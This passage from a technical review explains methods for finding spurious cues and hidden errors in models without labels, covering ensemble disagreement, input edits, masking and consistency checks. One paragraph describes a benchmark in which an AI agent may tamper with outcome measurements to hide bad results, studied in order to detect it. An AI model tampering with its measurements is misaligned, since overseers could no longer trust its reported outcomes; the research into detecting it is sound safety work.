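When a few labels are available, they are best used on these disagreements, because a label for a photograph on which the models agree cannot distinguish them. In the sponge example, if the outline marks the sponge, labelling one randomly chosen disagreement identifies the better model 87% of the time, and taking the majority of three labels does so 95% of the time. On the bird photographs, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group after using 16 labels to choose between its two heads. With four labels, it did better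 than two other methods did with 128.

DivDis uses about twice as much compute per training step as ordinary training, because the network also processes a batch of unlabelled inputs. D-BAT trains a separate network for each model. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) describes training models to disagree on supplied data as compute-intensive.

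### How common the mixed cases must be

The main limitation is that each method works best at a particular share of mixed cases. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with points in a square. The true rule separates left from right, and the wrong one separates top from bottom. The labelled points lie only in the top-left and bottom-right quarters, where both rules give the same answers. The first model learns the wrong rule.

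When every unlabelled point was a mixed case, D-BAT's second model found the true rule. Sequential DivDis, a version that trains its models one after the other, found a diagonal halfway between the two rules. When half of the points were mixed cases, sequential DivDis found the true rule and D-BAT reversed the wrong rule. These results match the table above, where D-BAT's penalty is lowest at 100% disagreement and DivDis's at 50%.

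Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten digit to a car or a truck. Both methods lost up to 30 points of accuracy when the share of mixed cases differed from the share at which they worked best, and neither adjusting the weight on disagreement nor training more models made up for the loss. The loss can be smaller. Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on images that joined a digit to a coat or a dress, as in Murali and colleagues' experiment. The digit conflicted with the garment in about half of the unlabelled images, yet the better D-BAT model scored 94.8%, compared with 52.9% for ordinary training.

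ACE is more flexible, but only when the share of mixed cases is at or above its lower bound. Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets, varying that share from 10% to 100%. With a bound of 10%, ACE did best when 10% of inputs were mixed cases. With a bound of 50%, it did best when at least half of the inputs were mixed cases, but did poorly below that. At the sponge site, a bound of 10% would be safe, but a bound of 50% would force the models to disagree on ordinary photographs.

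The team doesn't know that the true share is 40%, but may be able to estimate it without labels. Daniels and colleagues run ACE with several bounds and look for the point where the penalty on held-back data starts to rise, which happens when ACE runs out of natural disagreements. The signal was very strong on artificial datasets and moderately strong on realistic ones. However, the researchers chose the cut-off using the true shares and test results, so it may not work as well on a new dataset.

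### Choosing what the models can see

The kind of network also matters. Benoit and colleagues tried different architectures and pretraining methods on the bird photographs and on pictures of household and office objects. Using the second-best choice instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and no choice was best on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet was a poor predictor, since the network that scored highest there did badly on both. Training up to five models instead of two did not eliminate the difference.

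The best architecture can depend on the unlabelled data. In two tests with the same labelled images but different unlabelled ones, D-BAT first scored 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using a convolutional one. In the second test, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and the convolutional one 77.0%. The two kinds of network learn different cues first, and D-BAT did well only when the cue its first model had learned always conflicted with the right answer in the unlabelled images.

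Benoit and colleagues also prove that every pair of models in a large collection can disagree on at least half of the unlabelled inputs while none of the models beats guessing. Disagreement alone is therefore not enough, and the search succeeds only if the network's own tendencies lead it towards useful features. In these experiments the researchers always chose the more accurate model, so even the good scores assume that the user can identify it.

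A team that already suspects a cue can avoid part of this uncertainty by restricting what each model sees. In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) trained one network on images reduced to their edges, which removes most texture, and another that could use only small patches, which hides the overall shape. The correlation between which test images each network got right was 0.14 for this pair, compared with 0.60 for two ordinary networks with different random starts.

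In the same way, the sponge team could train one model on edges and another on small patches of ground. This doesn't require any particular share of mixed cases, and the team knows roughly what each model can use. But the separation is imperfect because rocks have edges too. The models also wouldn't reveal a cue that nobody had thought of.

### Choosing between the models without labels

We can't tell from the unlabelled photographs which model uses the right cue, because the photographs are identical on the two seabeds described at the start, and so training produces the same pair of models on both. D-BAT's first model tends to use the easier cue, but that cue can be the right one, as rock is on the second seabed.

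Further training on the new photographs doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Self-training trains a model on unlabelled data, using the model's own answers as labels. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, prove that this can remove a wrong feature if the model starts out fairly accurate on the new data and doesn't rely on that feature too heavily. But if the model gives the stable feature no weight, as the sponge network does with the outline on the first seabed, self-training can strengthen its reliance on the wrong one.

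One way to bring in outside knowledge is to show a person which part of an image each model uses. Lee and colleagues did this with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that matter most to an answer, on images of a digit next to a vehicle. In a single training image, Grad-CAM highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other. Anyone who knew that the task was to recognise vehicles could choose the second head without a deployment label. But *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) warns that such explanations may fail to reveal a cue that nobody suspects, so they are better used after the disagreements between models have suggested what to look for.

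Knowledge of causes can also settle which model to trust, as it did when Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on language models. Their benchmark includes several measurements of whether an AI agent's actions had a good outcome. These are accurate in the labelled data, but in the unlabelled data the agent may have tampered with them to hide a bad outcome, so "all measurements indicate success" is a wrong feature. Because tampering only makes bad outcomes look good, the model to trust when the two models disagree is the one that predicts a bad outcome.

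ACE came within 1% of the best existing method on one of the two datasets. On the other, it beat DivDis and the weaker methods but not the best one, which looks for signs of tampering inside the model. ACE used less information, since it did not use the measurements in the unlabelled data. The language models had only 350 million and 1 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about current models. They also do not establish the suggestion in an earlier paper on ACE, *CoinRun* (2023), that it could scale to a full solution to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

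A team that already knows a feature is stable can use it to adapt a model to a new environment, as well as to choose between models. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) presents Stable Feature Boosting, a method that finds stable features by comparing labelled data from several environments. In a new environment, the method uses these features to predict provisional labels, then learns from those labels how the unstable features relate to the true label there. The provisional labels can contain many errors, as long as they are better than chance and there is enough unlabelled data.

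For this to work, the stable and unstable features must be independent once the label and the environment are fixed. Suppose the sponge team knows that the outline is stable, and that an outline-based model is right 90% of the time both on sponges and on everything else, whatever the ground. At the new site, it answers "sponge" for 58% of the photographs that show rock. If p is the true share of sponges among them, then

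0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.58,

so p = 60%. At the old sites, every photograph of rock showed a sponge. The team has therefore found, without a single new label, that rock has become a much weaker cue. If sponges on rock had fainter outlines than sponges on sand, the model would miss more of them and this estimate would be too low.

The sponge team's own data can't show that the outline is stable, so the team needs a biologist's knowledge or labelled photographs from somewhere else. If the biologist is wrong and rock is the reliable cue, the equation still gives 60%, even though every photograph of rock shows a sponge.

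## Testing a suspected cue by editing the input

A biologist who has seen which photographs the models disagree on may suspect that the deployed network relies on rock. The team can test this by swapping rock for sand and sand for rock in reference photographs, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the network on both versions. If the answers change, the network uses the ground as a cue.

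In the running example, the network misjudges the ground in 10% of photographs. If its errors on the original and the edited ground are independent, swapping the ground changes its answer in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of photographs. Erasing a sponge and keeping the rock never changes the answer. If the network relied on the outline instead, its answer would change when the sponge was erased but not when the ground was swapped.

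The test needs no deployment labels, because each edited photograph keeps the label of the original. The team can also use the results to estimate accuracy at the new site. The network is right on only 10% of the swapped photographs, so if 40% of the photographs at the new site are mixed cases, its accuracy there should be the 58% calculated at the start, rather than the 88% estimated from its confidence.

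This estimate holds only if the outline marks the sponge, so that the swap preserves the label. The test shows which feature the network relies on, but someone who knows about sponges has to decide whether that feature is wrong. This knowledge can be easier to get than a label. A biologist may be sure that a sponge is still a sponge on sand but unable to tell what a particular photograph from the new site shows.

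### PEEL

Alavi's procedure, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), adds checks on the edits themselves:

1. Propose candidate edits, such as replacing the background, removing a watermark or changing the colours.
2. Apply each edit to held-out images. A validator, usually another AI model, discards the results in which it thinks the object has changed.
3. Measure how far each edit moves the gap between the model's scores for the possible answers. Keep the edits that move it significantly more than placebo edits, such as mirroring or slight cropping, which should make no difference.
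4. Audit 50 accepted edits of each remaining type. Drop the type if the 95% upper limit on its share of label-changing edits is above 15%. When all 50 are good, the upper limit is 5.8%.
5. Retrain the model on edited images with their original labels, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Repeat until no new edit beats the placebos.

The first four steps are enough to detect reliance on a cue.

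PEEL measures scores because a network can rely on a cue even when editing that cue doesn't change its answer. In one experiment, Alavi added eight artificial cues, such as coloured patches and borders, to photographs of cats and dogs. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time. Changing any one of them altered at most 1.3% of the network's answers, because the other seven still favoured the original answer. A test based on changed answers detected none of the cues in three of five training runs, while the test based on scores detected all eight in every run.

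Alavi also tested PEEL on photographs of water birds and land birds with two wrong features, the background and a watermark. An ordinary network was 98.9% accurate on data like its training data, but 66.5% when both cues were misleading. The candidates included an exact edit for each cue and a trap edit that replaced the bird with one of the other kind. All three changed the scores. In the audit, all 50 accepted examples of the trap were bad, so PEEL dropped it. After retraining, accuracy in the worst group was 98.2%, compared with 85.6% when Alavi skipped the audit.

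### Finding candidates without labels

Someone still has to propose the cues to test. A version called MD-PEEL (mistake-driven PEEL) looks for candidates by comparing images that the model gets wrong or barely right with training images that it gets right with confidence. One AI model describes the images in words, and a language model turns the differences into guesses, such as "waterfront scenes". The language model then matches each guess to an available edit, if one fits.

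The version without labels uses low-confidence images and images on which two training runs disagree in place of the model's mistakes. It confirmed the same edits as the labelled version in all nine runs with exact edits (three runs on each of three datasets). This is encouraging, but the library contained only three edits: swapping the background, adding or removing a watermark, and swapping an object beside the main one.

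The held-out images also included mixed cases on which the model was unsure. In one dataset, the background conflicted with the bird in 79% of the land-bird images it was unsure about and in none of those it was confident about. The sponge network, by contrast, is confident about sponges on sand, and a second training run that also relies on rock would agree with it. The photographs it is unsure about are mostly silty, so MD-PEEL would probably propose silt as the cue. The team would do better to start from disagreements with a model trained to use a different feature.

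Many of the confirmed guesses did not name a true cue. In the labelled version, 50% to 61% of them, depending on the dataset, contained a keyword that Alavi had listed in advance, or 61% to 67% if plurals counted. These figures are somewhat too low, because some guesses counted as misses used other words for the background, such as "seaside". But the statistical test rejected none of the 89 first-round guesses that had a matching edit.

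The placebos in those runs, slight changes in brightness and blur, were too weak, because almost any large edit lowers the score of an image the model was extremely confident about. When Alavi tried edits that left the cue's value unchanged, such as replacing one forest with another, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30. With edits like these as the placebo, it confirmed none of 64 false candidates and still confirmed all 34 real ones. Alavi chose this placebo after seeing the first results, so it needs testing on new data. For the sponge team, the right placebo for replacing rock with sand would be replacing rock with different rock.

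### Exact and generated edits

Alavi could make exact edits by rebuilding the images from separate objects and backgrounds. For ordinary photographs, a team needs an image generator, and the results are weaker. The table gives the worst group's accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Wrong features | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | Background and watermark | 66.5 | 98.0 | 78.9 |
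| Waterbirds | Background | 74.1 | 93.5 | 80.0 |
| UrbanCars | Background and nearby object | 20.0 | 94.1 | 72.0 |
| Spawrious, easier version (dog breeds) | Background | 55.1 | – | 73.2 |
| Spawrious, harder version | Background | 34.1 | – | 46.5 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Person's sex | 44.8 | – | 42.8 |

The generator rarely damaged the object, because Alavi protected that part of the image. Without protection, one editor redrew the object in at least 75% of its edits, and the validator accepted many of these. The remaining problem was that only 14–43% of accepted edits changed the type of background, although some were meant to do something else. The validator often reported success when the type of background had not changed.

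This failure is especially misleading when a team only wants to detect reliance. If the edit leaves the cue in place, the answers stay the same and the model looks safe. The team should therefore check that each edit changed the cue and preserved the label.

### How fixing one cue can expose another

A network can rely on several wrong features that compensate for each other. Suppose the outline contributes 1.4 points to the sponge network's decision, the ground 2.9 and the colour of the water 2.0. When only the colour favours the wrong answer, the total for the right answer is 1.4 + 2.9 − 2.0 = 2.3, so the network answers correctly. If retraining removes the network's reliance on the ground, the total falls to 1.4 − 2.0 = −0.6, and it gets the same case wrong.

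The same fix helps when both cues mislead, raising the total from −3.5 to −0.6. Removing reliance on the colour as well raises it to 1.4. Alavi proves that, for models of this kind, an additional fix never lowers accuracy in the worst group but can lower it in other groups.

The results on bird photographs showed this pattern. Fixing the background alone lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Fixing the watermark alone lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. In the experiment with eight cues, fixing four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where the only misleading cues were some of the other four. A team that fixes one cue should therefore retest the others, even if changing them made little difference before.

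### When the validator accepts bad edits

Suppose an edit accidentally turns a sponge into a lump of sediment, but the photograph keeps the label "sponge". If the team retrains on many such photographs, the network learns to distrust the outline. In Alavi's simple model, retraining still gives the right answer on every kind of mixed case as long as the share of bad edits is below

δ* = (p − s) / (2p − 1).

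Here p is how often the stable feature matches the label in training, and s is the probability of a label when all the unfixed wrong features point to it. With p = 95% and one unfixed wrong feature that matches the label 90% of the time, the limit is 0.05/0.90 = 5.6%. When no wrong features remain, s is 50% and the limit rises to 50%. Bad edits are therefore most harmful while some wrong features remain unfixed.

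On the bird photographs, with only the background fixed, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits were bad. Alavi had predicted a limit of 10%, but the predicted limit fell to 3% once the formula accounted for one kind of bird making up only 21% of the data.

Bad edits can do much more harm when a network is trained until it fits every example. In a simulation without noise, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy in the worst group to zero. That edit showed the wrong object with the remaining cues, so the model could fit it only by relying on those cues over the object. Stronger regularisation, which penalises a close fit, made the model more tolerant of bad edits.

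An AI validator can also be easy to fool. Alavi trained a network to find edits that would change a classifier's answers, with CLIP as the validator. CLIP accepted 79% of the object-altering edits on the cat and dog images and 92% on the birds. Some of these edits replaced the cat or dog with stripes, but CLIP had to choose between the two animals and still slightly favoured the original label. CLIP also relied on the cues itself, and its accuracy was only 73.6% on the group of birds it classified worst. A validator that relied on rock would reject a sponge on sand and accept an edit that removed the sponge but left the rock.

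### An upper limit on the error

Alavi also derives a certificate, an upper limit on the error under the tested edits. A model can be wrong on a label-preserving edit only if it was wrong on the original or if the edit changed its answer. With probability at least 1 − α,

error ≤ e + √[ln(3/α) / (2n)] + maxₜ {cₜ + √[ln(3τ/α) / (2nₜ)]} / (1 − dₜ).

Here e is the measured error on n labelled reference inputs, and τ is the number of edit types. For type t, cₜ is the share of the nₜ accepted edits that changed the answer, and dₜ is the audited upper limit on the share of bad edits. The square roots allow for chance variation in the samples. Dividing by 1 − dₜ allows for bad edits that left the answer unchanged and so made the model look more stable than it is.

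Suppose the reference error is 8% on 10,000 inputs, and 5% of answers changed over 2,000 accepted edits of one type. The audited limit on bad edits is 4%, which takes about 100 audited edits without a bad one. At 95% confidence,

8% + 1.4% + (5% + 3.2%) / 0.96 ≈ 18%.

The certificate covers only mixtures of original data and data in which each example has one of the tested edits. In one simulation, two edits gave errors of 32.5% and 28% when applied separately and 100% when applied together. If the team has tested only edits to the ground, the 18% doesn't apply to a site where the water is also greener.

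The validator must also accept edits regardless of whether they change the model's answer. When Alavi simulated a validator that rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed the answer, the true error exceeded the limit in 98% of trials, compared with none of 200 trials when the validator met this requirement. The inputs and the audit must also be new, because reusing data from the search for cues would bias the result. On the bird photographs, the limits were between 7.8% and 8.9%, while the true error was below 2%.

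### Removing cues from text

Text is easier to edit than photographs, and a simple program can verify that a word has been removed. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses this to test text classifiers. A language model reads training examples and proposes cues as short executable rules, such as whether a sentence contains "never". The method keeps a rule only if the cue is associated with a label in two separate parts of the training data and the classifier chooses that label unusually often when the cue is present but the label is wrong.

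A language model then rewrites examples to remove the cue while preserving the meaning. The rule confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is unchanged. The classifier counts as using the cue if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT used nine of ten cues in the data, and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pairing of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this cue raised the odds of its associated label tenfold.

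None of the 13 cues that Ravuru and Srivastava could test on film reviews affected BERT's answers. They expected this, because words such as "wonderful" are part of what the task measures. Redundancy could also produce this result, since removing one positive word usually leaves others in the review.

In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept their label. The other six put the 95% upper limit on the rate of bad edits at 11.5%, which would pass PEEL's audit. Rewriting can also change other properties of a sentence, and the method often removes several cues at once, so the measured effect may overstate each cue's importance.

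UNMASK can find only cues that can be expressed as a rule, which excludes topic and style. But its rules can compare two sentences, which helped it find that BERT relies on overlapping words. MD-PEEL searched the same kind of data, and almost all the cues it confirmed were differences in style.

### Showing only the object or only the cue

Instead of replacing the cue, one can remove everything else. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a cue that often matched the label. They then showed the network the clothing alone and the cue alone, and calculated

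foreground preference = accuracy on the object alone − accuracy on the cue alone.

If the sponge network scores 50% on outlines without any ground and 90% on ground without any outline, its foreground preference is −40 points.

When the cue was a coloured square in the corner, the network did better on the square alone than on the clothing alone, even when the square matched the label only half the time in training. When the cue was the background, the network did better on the cue alone only if the background was strongly correlated with the label. Masking is less suitable for a colour cast over the whole image, because the clothing is tinted too. Masked images also look unlike anything in the training data, which may partly explain a low score on one part.

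Dembinsky and colleagues also found that a reassuring explanation cannot replace such a test. Some of their networks had learned to produce heat maps that highlighted the clothing. This raised the clothing's average share of the heat map by up to 14 points, but it raised accuracy with randomly assigned cues by at most 1.6 points. Training on images of the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

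### Models that combine images and text

A model that reads an X-ray together with a doctor's report may rely too much on one of them. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents counterfactual modality attribution, a method that searches for small edits to the image and the text that together change the model's answer. It then restores the original image and text separately.

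Let v be the log-odds of the original answer, which is zero at 50% probability and rises as the model becomes more certain. In an invented example, v is 3.0 for the original pair, 2.0 with only the original image, −2.0 with only the original text and −2.5 with both edited. The contributions are

image: 2.0 − (−2.5) = 4.5

text: −2.0 − (−2.5) = 0.5

interaction: 3.0 − 2.0 − (−2.0) + (−2.5) = 0.5.

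The image therefore accounts for 82% of the total. The method compares these contributions with those for a reference set of inputs and flags unusual ones. It needs no deployment labels, and the edits don't have to preserve the label. A person looks at what changed the answer and decides whether it should have mattered. In one test, removing a hospital's marker from a chest X-ray changed the answer from "abnormal" to "normal".

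Hasić and colleagues planted cues in a small share of two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of X-rays. The method separated inputs on which the model relied on the cue from inputs without one, scoring 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on the X-rays, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. An existing method scored 0.985 and 1.000 but could not locate the cue. The edits overlapped with the planted cue by 97% on the digits and 84% on the X-rays.

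At a threshold that flags the most unusual 10% of the reference set, the method detected every image cue and 74% of the text cues, with no false alarms. At a 20% threshold, it detected 81% of the text cues, with false alarms on 4.4% of the digits and 6.7% of the X-rays. These rates are rough because each group contained at most 15 inputs. The method takes 45 to 71 seconds per input, or about five to eight days for 10,000 inputs on one processor.

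The method detects reliance that is unusual for the model, so it can miss a wrong feature that the model uses all the time. The planted cues were rare, appearing in 2% of the digits and 6% of the X-rays, but the sponge network relies on the ground in every photograph. Even if each photograph came with a written dive log, a strong contribution from the image would look normal, and the method would flag nothing.

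## Checking answers for consistency when no one knows the truth

Replacing rock with sand tests one suspected cue, but consistency checks can reveal errors before anyone suspects a cue. Each check tests whether a model's answers to related inputs satisfy a relation that must hold among the true answers. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form. Let x₁, …, xₙ be inputs and y₁, …, yₙ their unknown true answers. A check needs a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the answers, both simple enough for people to verify, such that

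P(x₁, …, xₙ) implies Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

The tester finds inputs that satisfy P and checks whether the model's answers satisfy Q. For example, a team can't win the football World Cup without getting past the group stage, so a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. The tester can check this without knowing anything about Argentina's players.

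A violation can also show the minimum size of the error. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a candidate will win and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that the candidate will not. If the true probability of winning is p, the two errors are |0.6 − p| and |0.6 − (1 − p)|. They add up to at least 20 points, so at least one forecast is off by 10 points or more. The errors could be much larger. If p is 5%, the forecasts are off by 55 and 35 points. Someone could also exploit the inconsistency by selling the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the candidate wins and one that pays $1 otherwise. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever happens.

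### Chess, forecasts and bail

Chess programs play far better than people, so no one can tell whether a program has rated a difficult position correctly. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the game, so the rating should not change. Among 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

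Another check is that playing the best available move should not change a position's rating. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a blunder for Black, and its estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after Black played it.

These failures are rare, and stronger play reduces them only slowly. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Random testing also misses many failures, and a search aimed at inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large ones.

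Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two older language models. The table gives the share of tests with a strong violation (above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

| Check | What the answers must satisfy | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
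| Monotonicity | Quantities such as the 100-metre world record move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase test. Prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation reduced strong negation violations to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose to 17.3% and violations of Bayes' rule to 68.6%.

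People often disagree about the right legal decision, but they can agree that a worse criminal record should not help a defendant. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 defendants, then changed each record in ten ways that made it clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it when the record was worse. The low rate doesn't mean that the other decisions were right, because the records contained only a few facts and the model could have judged them consistently with a simple but unjust rule.

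As in chess, targeted tests found more inconsistencies than random ones in a second model, which predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in the case rarely changed the model's prediction, but rewording whichever fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

A consistency violation proves an error only if correct answers must satisfy the relation being checked. A careless paraphrase can change a question's meaning, and then two different answers may both be right. Fluri and colleagues therefore checked their paraphrases by hand.

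### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

If more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, a team could compare forecasters today on questions about 2028. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistency and accuracy are related, using events that happened after the models' training data ended but whose outcomes were already known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

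They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, as in the ticket example but with a standard rule for how prices respond to bets. If the forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

V is zero when p + q = 1. For forecasts of 50% and 60%, V is 0.01. For 89% and 1%, it is 0.057, although both sums are ten points away from 100%. V is higher for the second pair because 1% is close to certainty, where a ten-point error matters more.

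The usefulness of the checks varied widely. The best one tested whether P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B). Across forecasters, its violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on prediction market questions and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, forecasters with more negation violations tended to be slightly more accurate. All ten checks combined gave 0.62 and 0.49. For comparison, the error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38.

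The study covered only a few forecasters, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlations therefore give some reason to prefer the more consistent of two forecasters, but not to trust any particular forecast. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly, even though its answers carry no information. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove inconsistencies. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

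Newer models do better on simple relations. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the language models it tested handled nested and mutually exclusive events correctly. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) still found consistency violations in a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with news searches. The paper compared several ways of correcting the forecasts. In the table, negative numbers are improvements.

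| Correction | Brier score | Violations of sums that must equal 100% | Violations between nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Move to the nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Use a language model without extra training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Use a model trained to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

Two methods removed every violation, and one of them made the forecasts less accurate. The most accurate forecasts were not perfectly consistent. The trained model also had access to the reasoning behind each forecast, and without that reasoning the improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%. Related forecasts can be made consistent in many ways, so choosing the right one requires evidence about the events themselves.

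### When the wrong answer stays the same

A consistency check can expose a wrong feature only if that feature differs between the related inputs. Suppose the sponge team mirrors each photograph, brightens it slightly and runs the network again. Neither change can turn a sponge into something else, so the answers should match. They do, because the network relies on the rock, which is still in every copy. At the new site, the network could pass this check on every photograph and still be only 58% accurate.

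A more sophisticated relation can have the same weakness. For example, if part of a photograph contains a sponge, the whole photograph must contain one too. The same is true of rock, so the network that relies on rock also passes this check.

The team would learn more by photographing the same spots before and after a current spread sand over the rock. Sponges don't appear or disappear overnight, but the network's answer would change from "sponge" to "no sponge", so one of the two answers must be wrong. The team still couldn't tell which.

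Asking a language model the same question repeatedly is the weakest check of this kind, because nothing in the input changes. The answers can differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered four-option, graduate-level science questions from the GPQA dataset 50 times each. The most common answer was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when at least 80% of the 50 answers agreed, so strong agreement was very weak evidence that an answer was right.

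Part of the agreement came from a wrong feature, the position of the options, which repeating a question in its original order couldn't reveal. Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the questions, which doesn't change the right answer. The most common answer stayed the same across all the orderings for only 56% of questions with GPT-4.1 and 35% with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined errors that a model repeated in all 15 additional samples. It tested semantic entropy, a method that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The method's score for separating right from wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated errors. It could hardly have done better on repeated errors, because there is no spread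 to measure when the answer never changes.

Larger models did not solve this problem. Tan and colleagues compared language models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama series. As the models grew, errors that varied across repetitions became much rarer, but errors that repeated stayed about as common or increased slightly. A growing share of the remaining errors therefore couldn't be revealed by repetition.

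More samples don't help much either. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference answer. If ρ is the correlation between two judgments of the same item, N judgments carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the half of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten judgments were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. With ρ at 0.50, even a million judgments would be worth less than two.

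### Consistent errors on financial questions

Changing the input helps, but many errors survive that too. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how many of GPT-5.5's and Claude Opus 4.5's errors did so, using 200 questions from each of four financial question sets. Three sets are multiple choice, two from levels 1 and 2 of the exams for chartered financial analysts (CFA) and one from the exams for chartered market technicians (CMT). The fourth, FinQA, asks for a number calculated from financial tables.

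The researchers changed the questions in up to ten ways, with three variants of each:

- reordering the options, relabelling them or rewording the wrong ones
- rewording the question, translating it or swapping conditions whose order doesn't matter
- adding true background information or irrelevant text
- negating the question, which changes the right answer
- repeating the question with different instructions for reasoning.

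One AI model wrote the variants and another checked them. Six combinations of tested, writing and checking models produced 23,170 observations. Each observation compares the tested model's answer to the original question with its answers to the three variants. The consistency score is 1 − H/ln n, where H is the entropy of the n answers. The score is 1 when all answers agree and 0 when all differ.

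| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of at least 0.8 | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Consistency below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All answers | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Suppose a bank accepts only answers with a consistency of at least 0.8. It keeps 20,792 of the 23,170 answers, and its error rate falls by a useful third or so, from 8.7% (2,014/23,170) to 5.8% (1,213/20,792). But the accepted answers still include 60% of the errors, and two-thirds of the rejected answers were right.

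Of the 1,213 consistent errors, 77.7% had the identical wrong answer throughout. That is 942 errors, exactly the number on the three multiple-choice sets, and the other 271 match the number on FinQA. The count therefore seems to include every multiple-choice error and no FinQA errors, perhaps because FinQA answers with the same value were written differently. If so, the true share is higher.

The scoring formula supports this reading. If three of four answers agree and one differs, the score is 0.59, so a multiple-choice answer can reach 0.8 only if all four agree. This also weakens one of the paper's arguments. Zhang and colleagues point out that consistent errors fell only from 7.2% to 5.05% of observations as they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1. But for multiple-choice questions, every threshold from 0.6 to 1 selects the same answers. The practical conclusion still holds, because a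 stricter threshold can't remove errors that already have a perfect score.

Consistent errors made up 48% of all errors on CFA level 1, 58% on CFA level 2, 60% on the CMT questions and 83% on FinQA. No single kind of change explained the problem. For each kind of change and each model, consistent errors made up between 3.5% and 9.7% of observations, except for Claude Opus 4.5 on negated questions (0.2%). Across the six combinations of models, they made up between 4.2% and 6.3% of observations.

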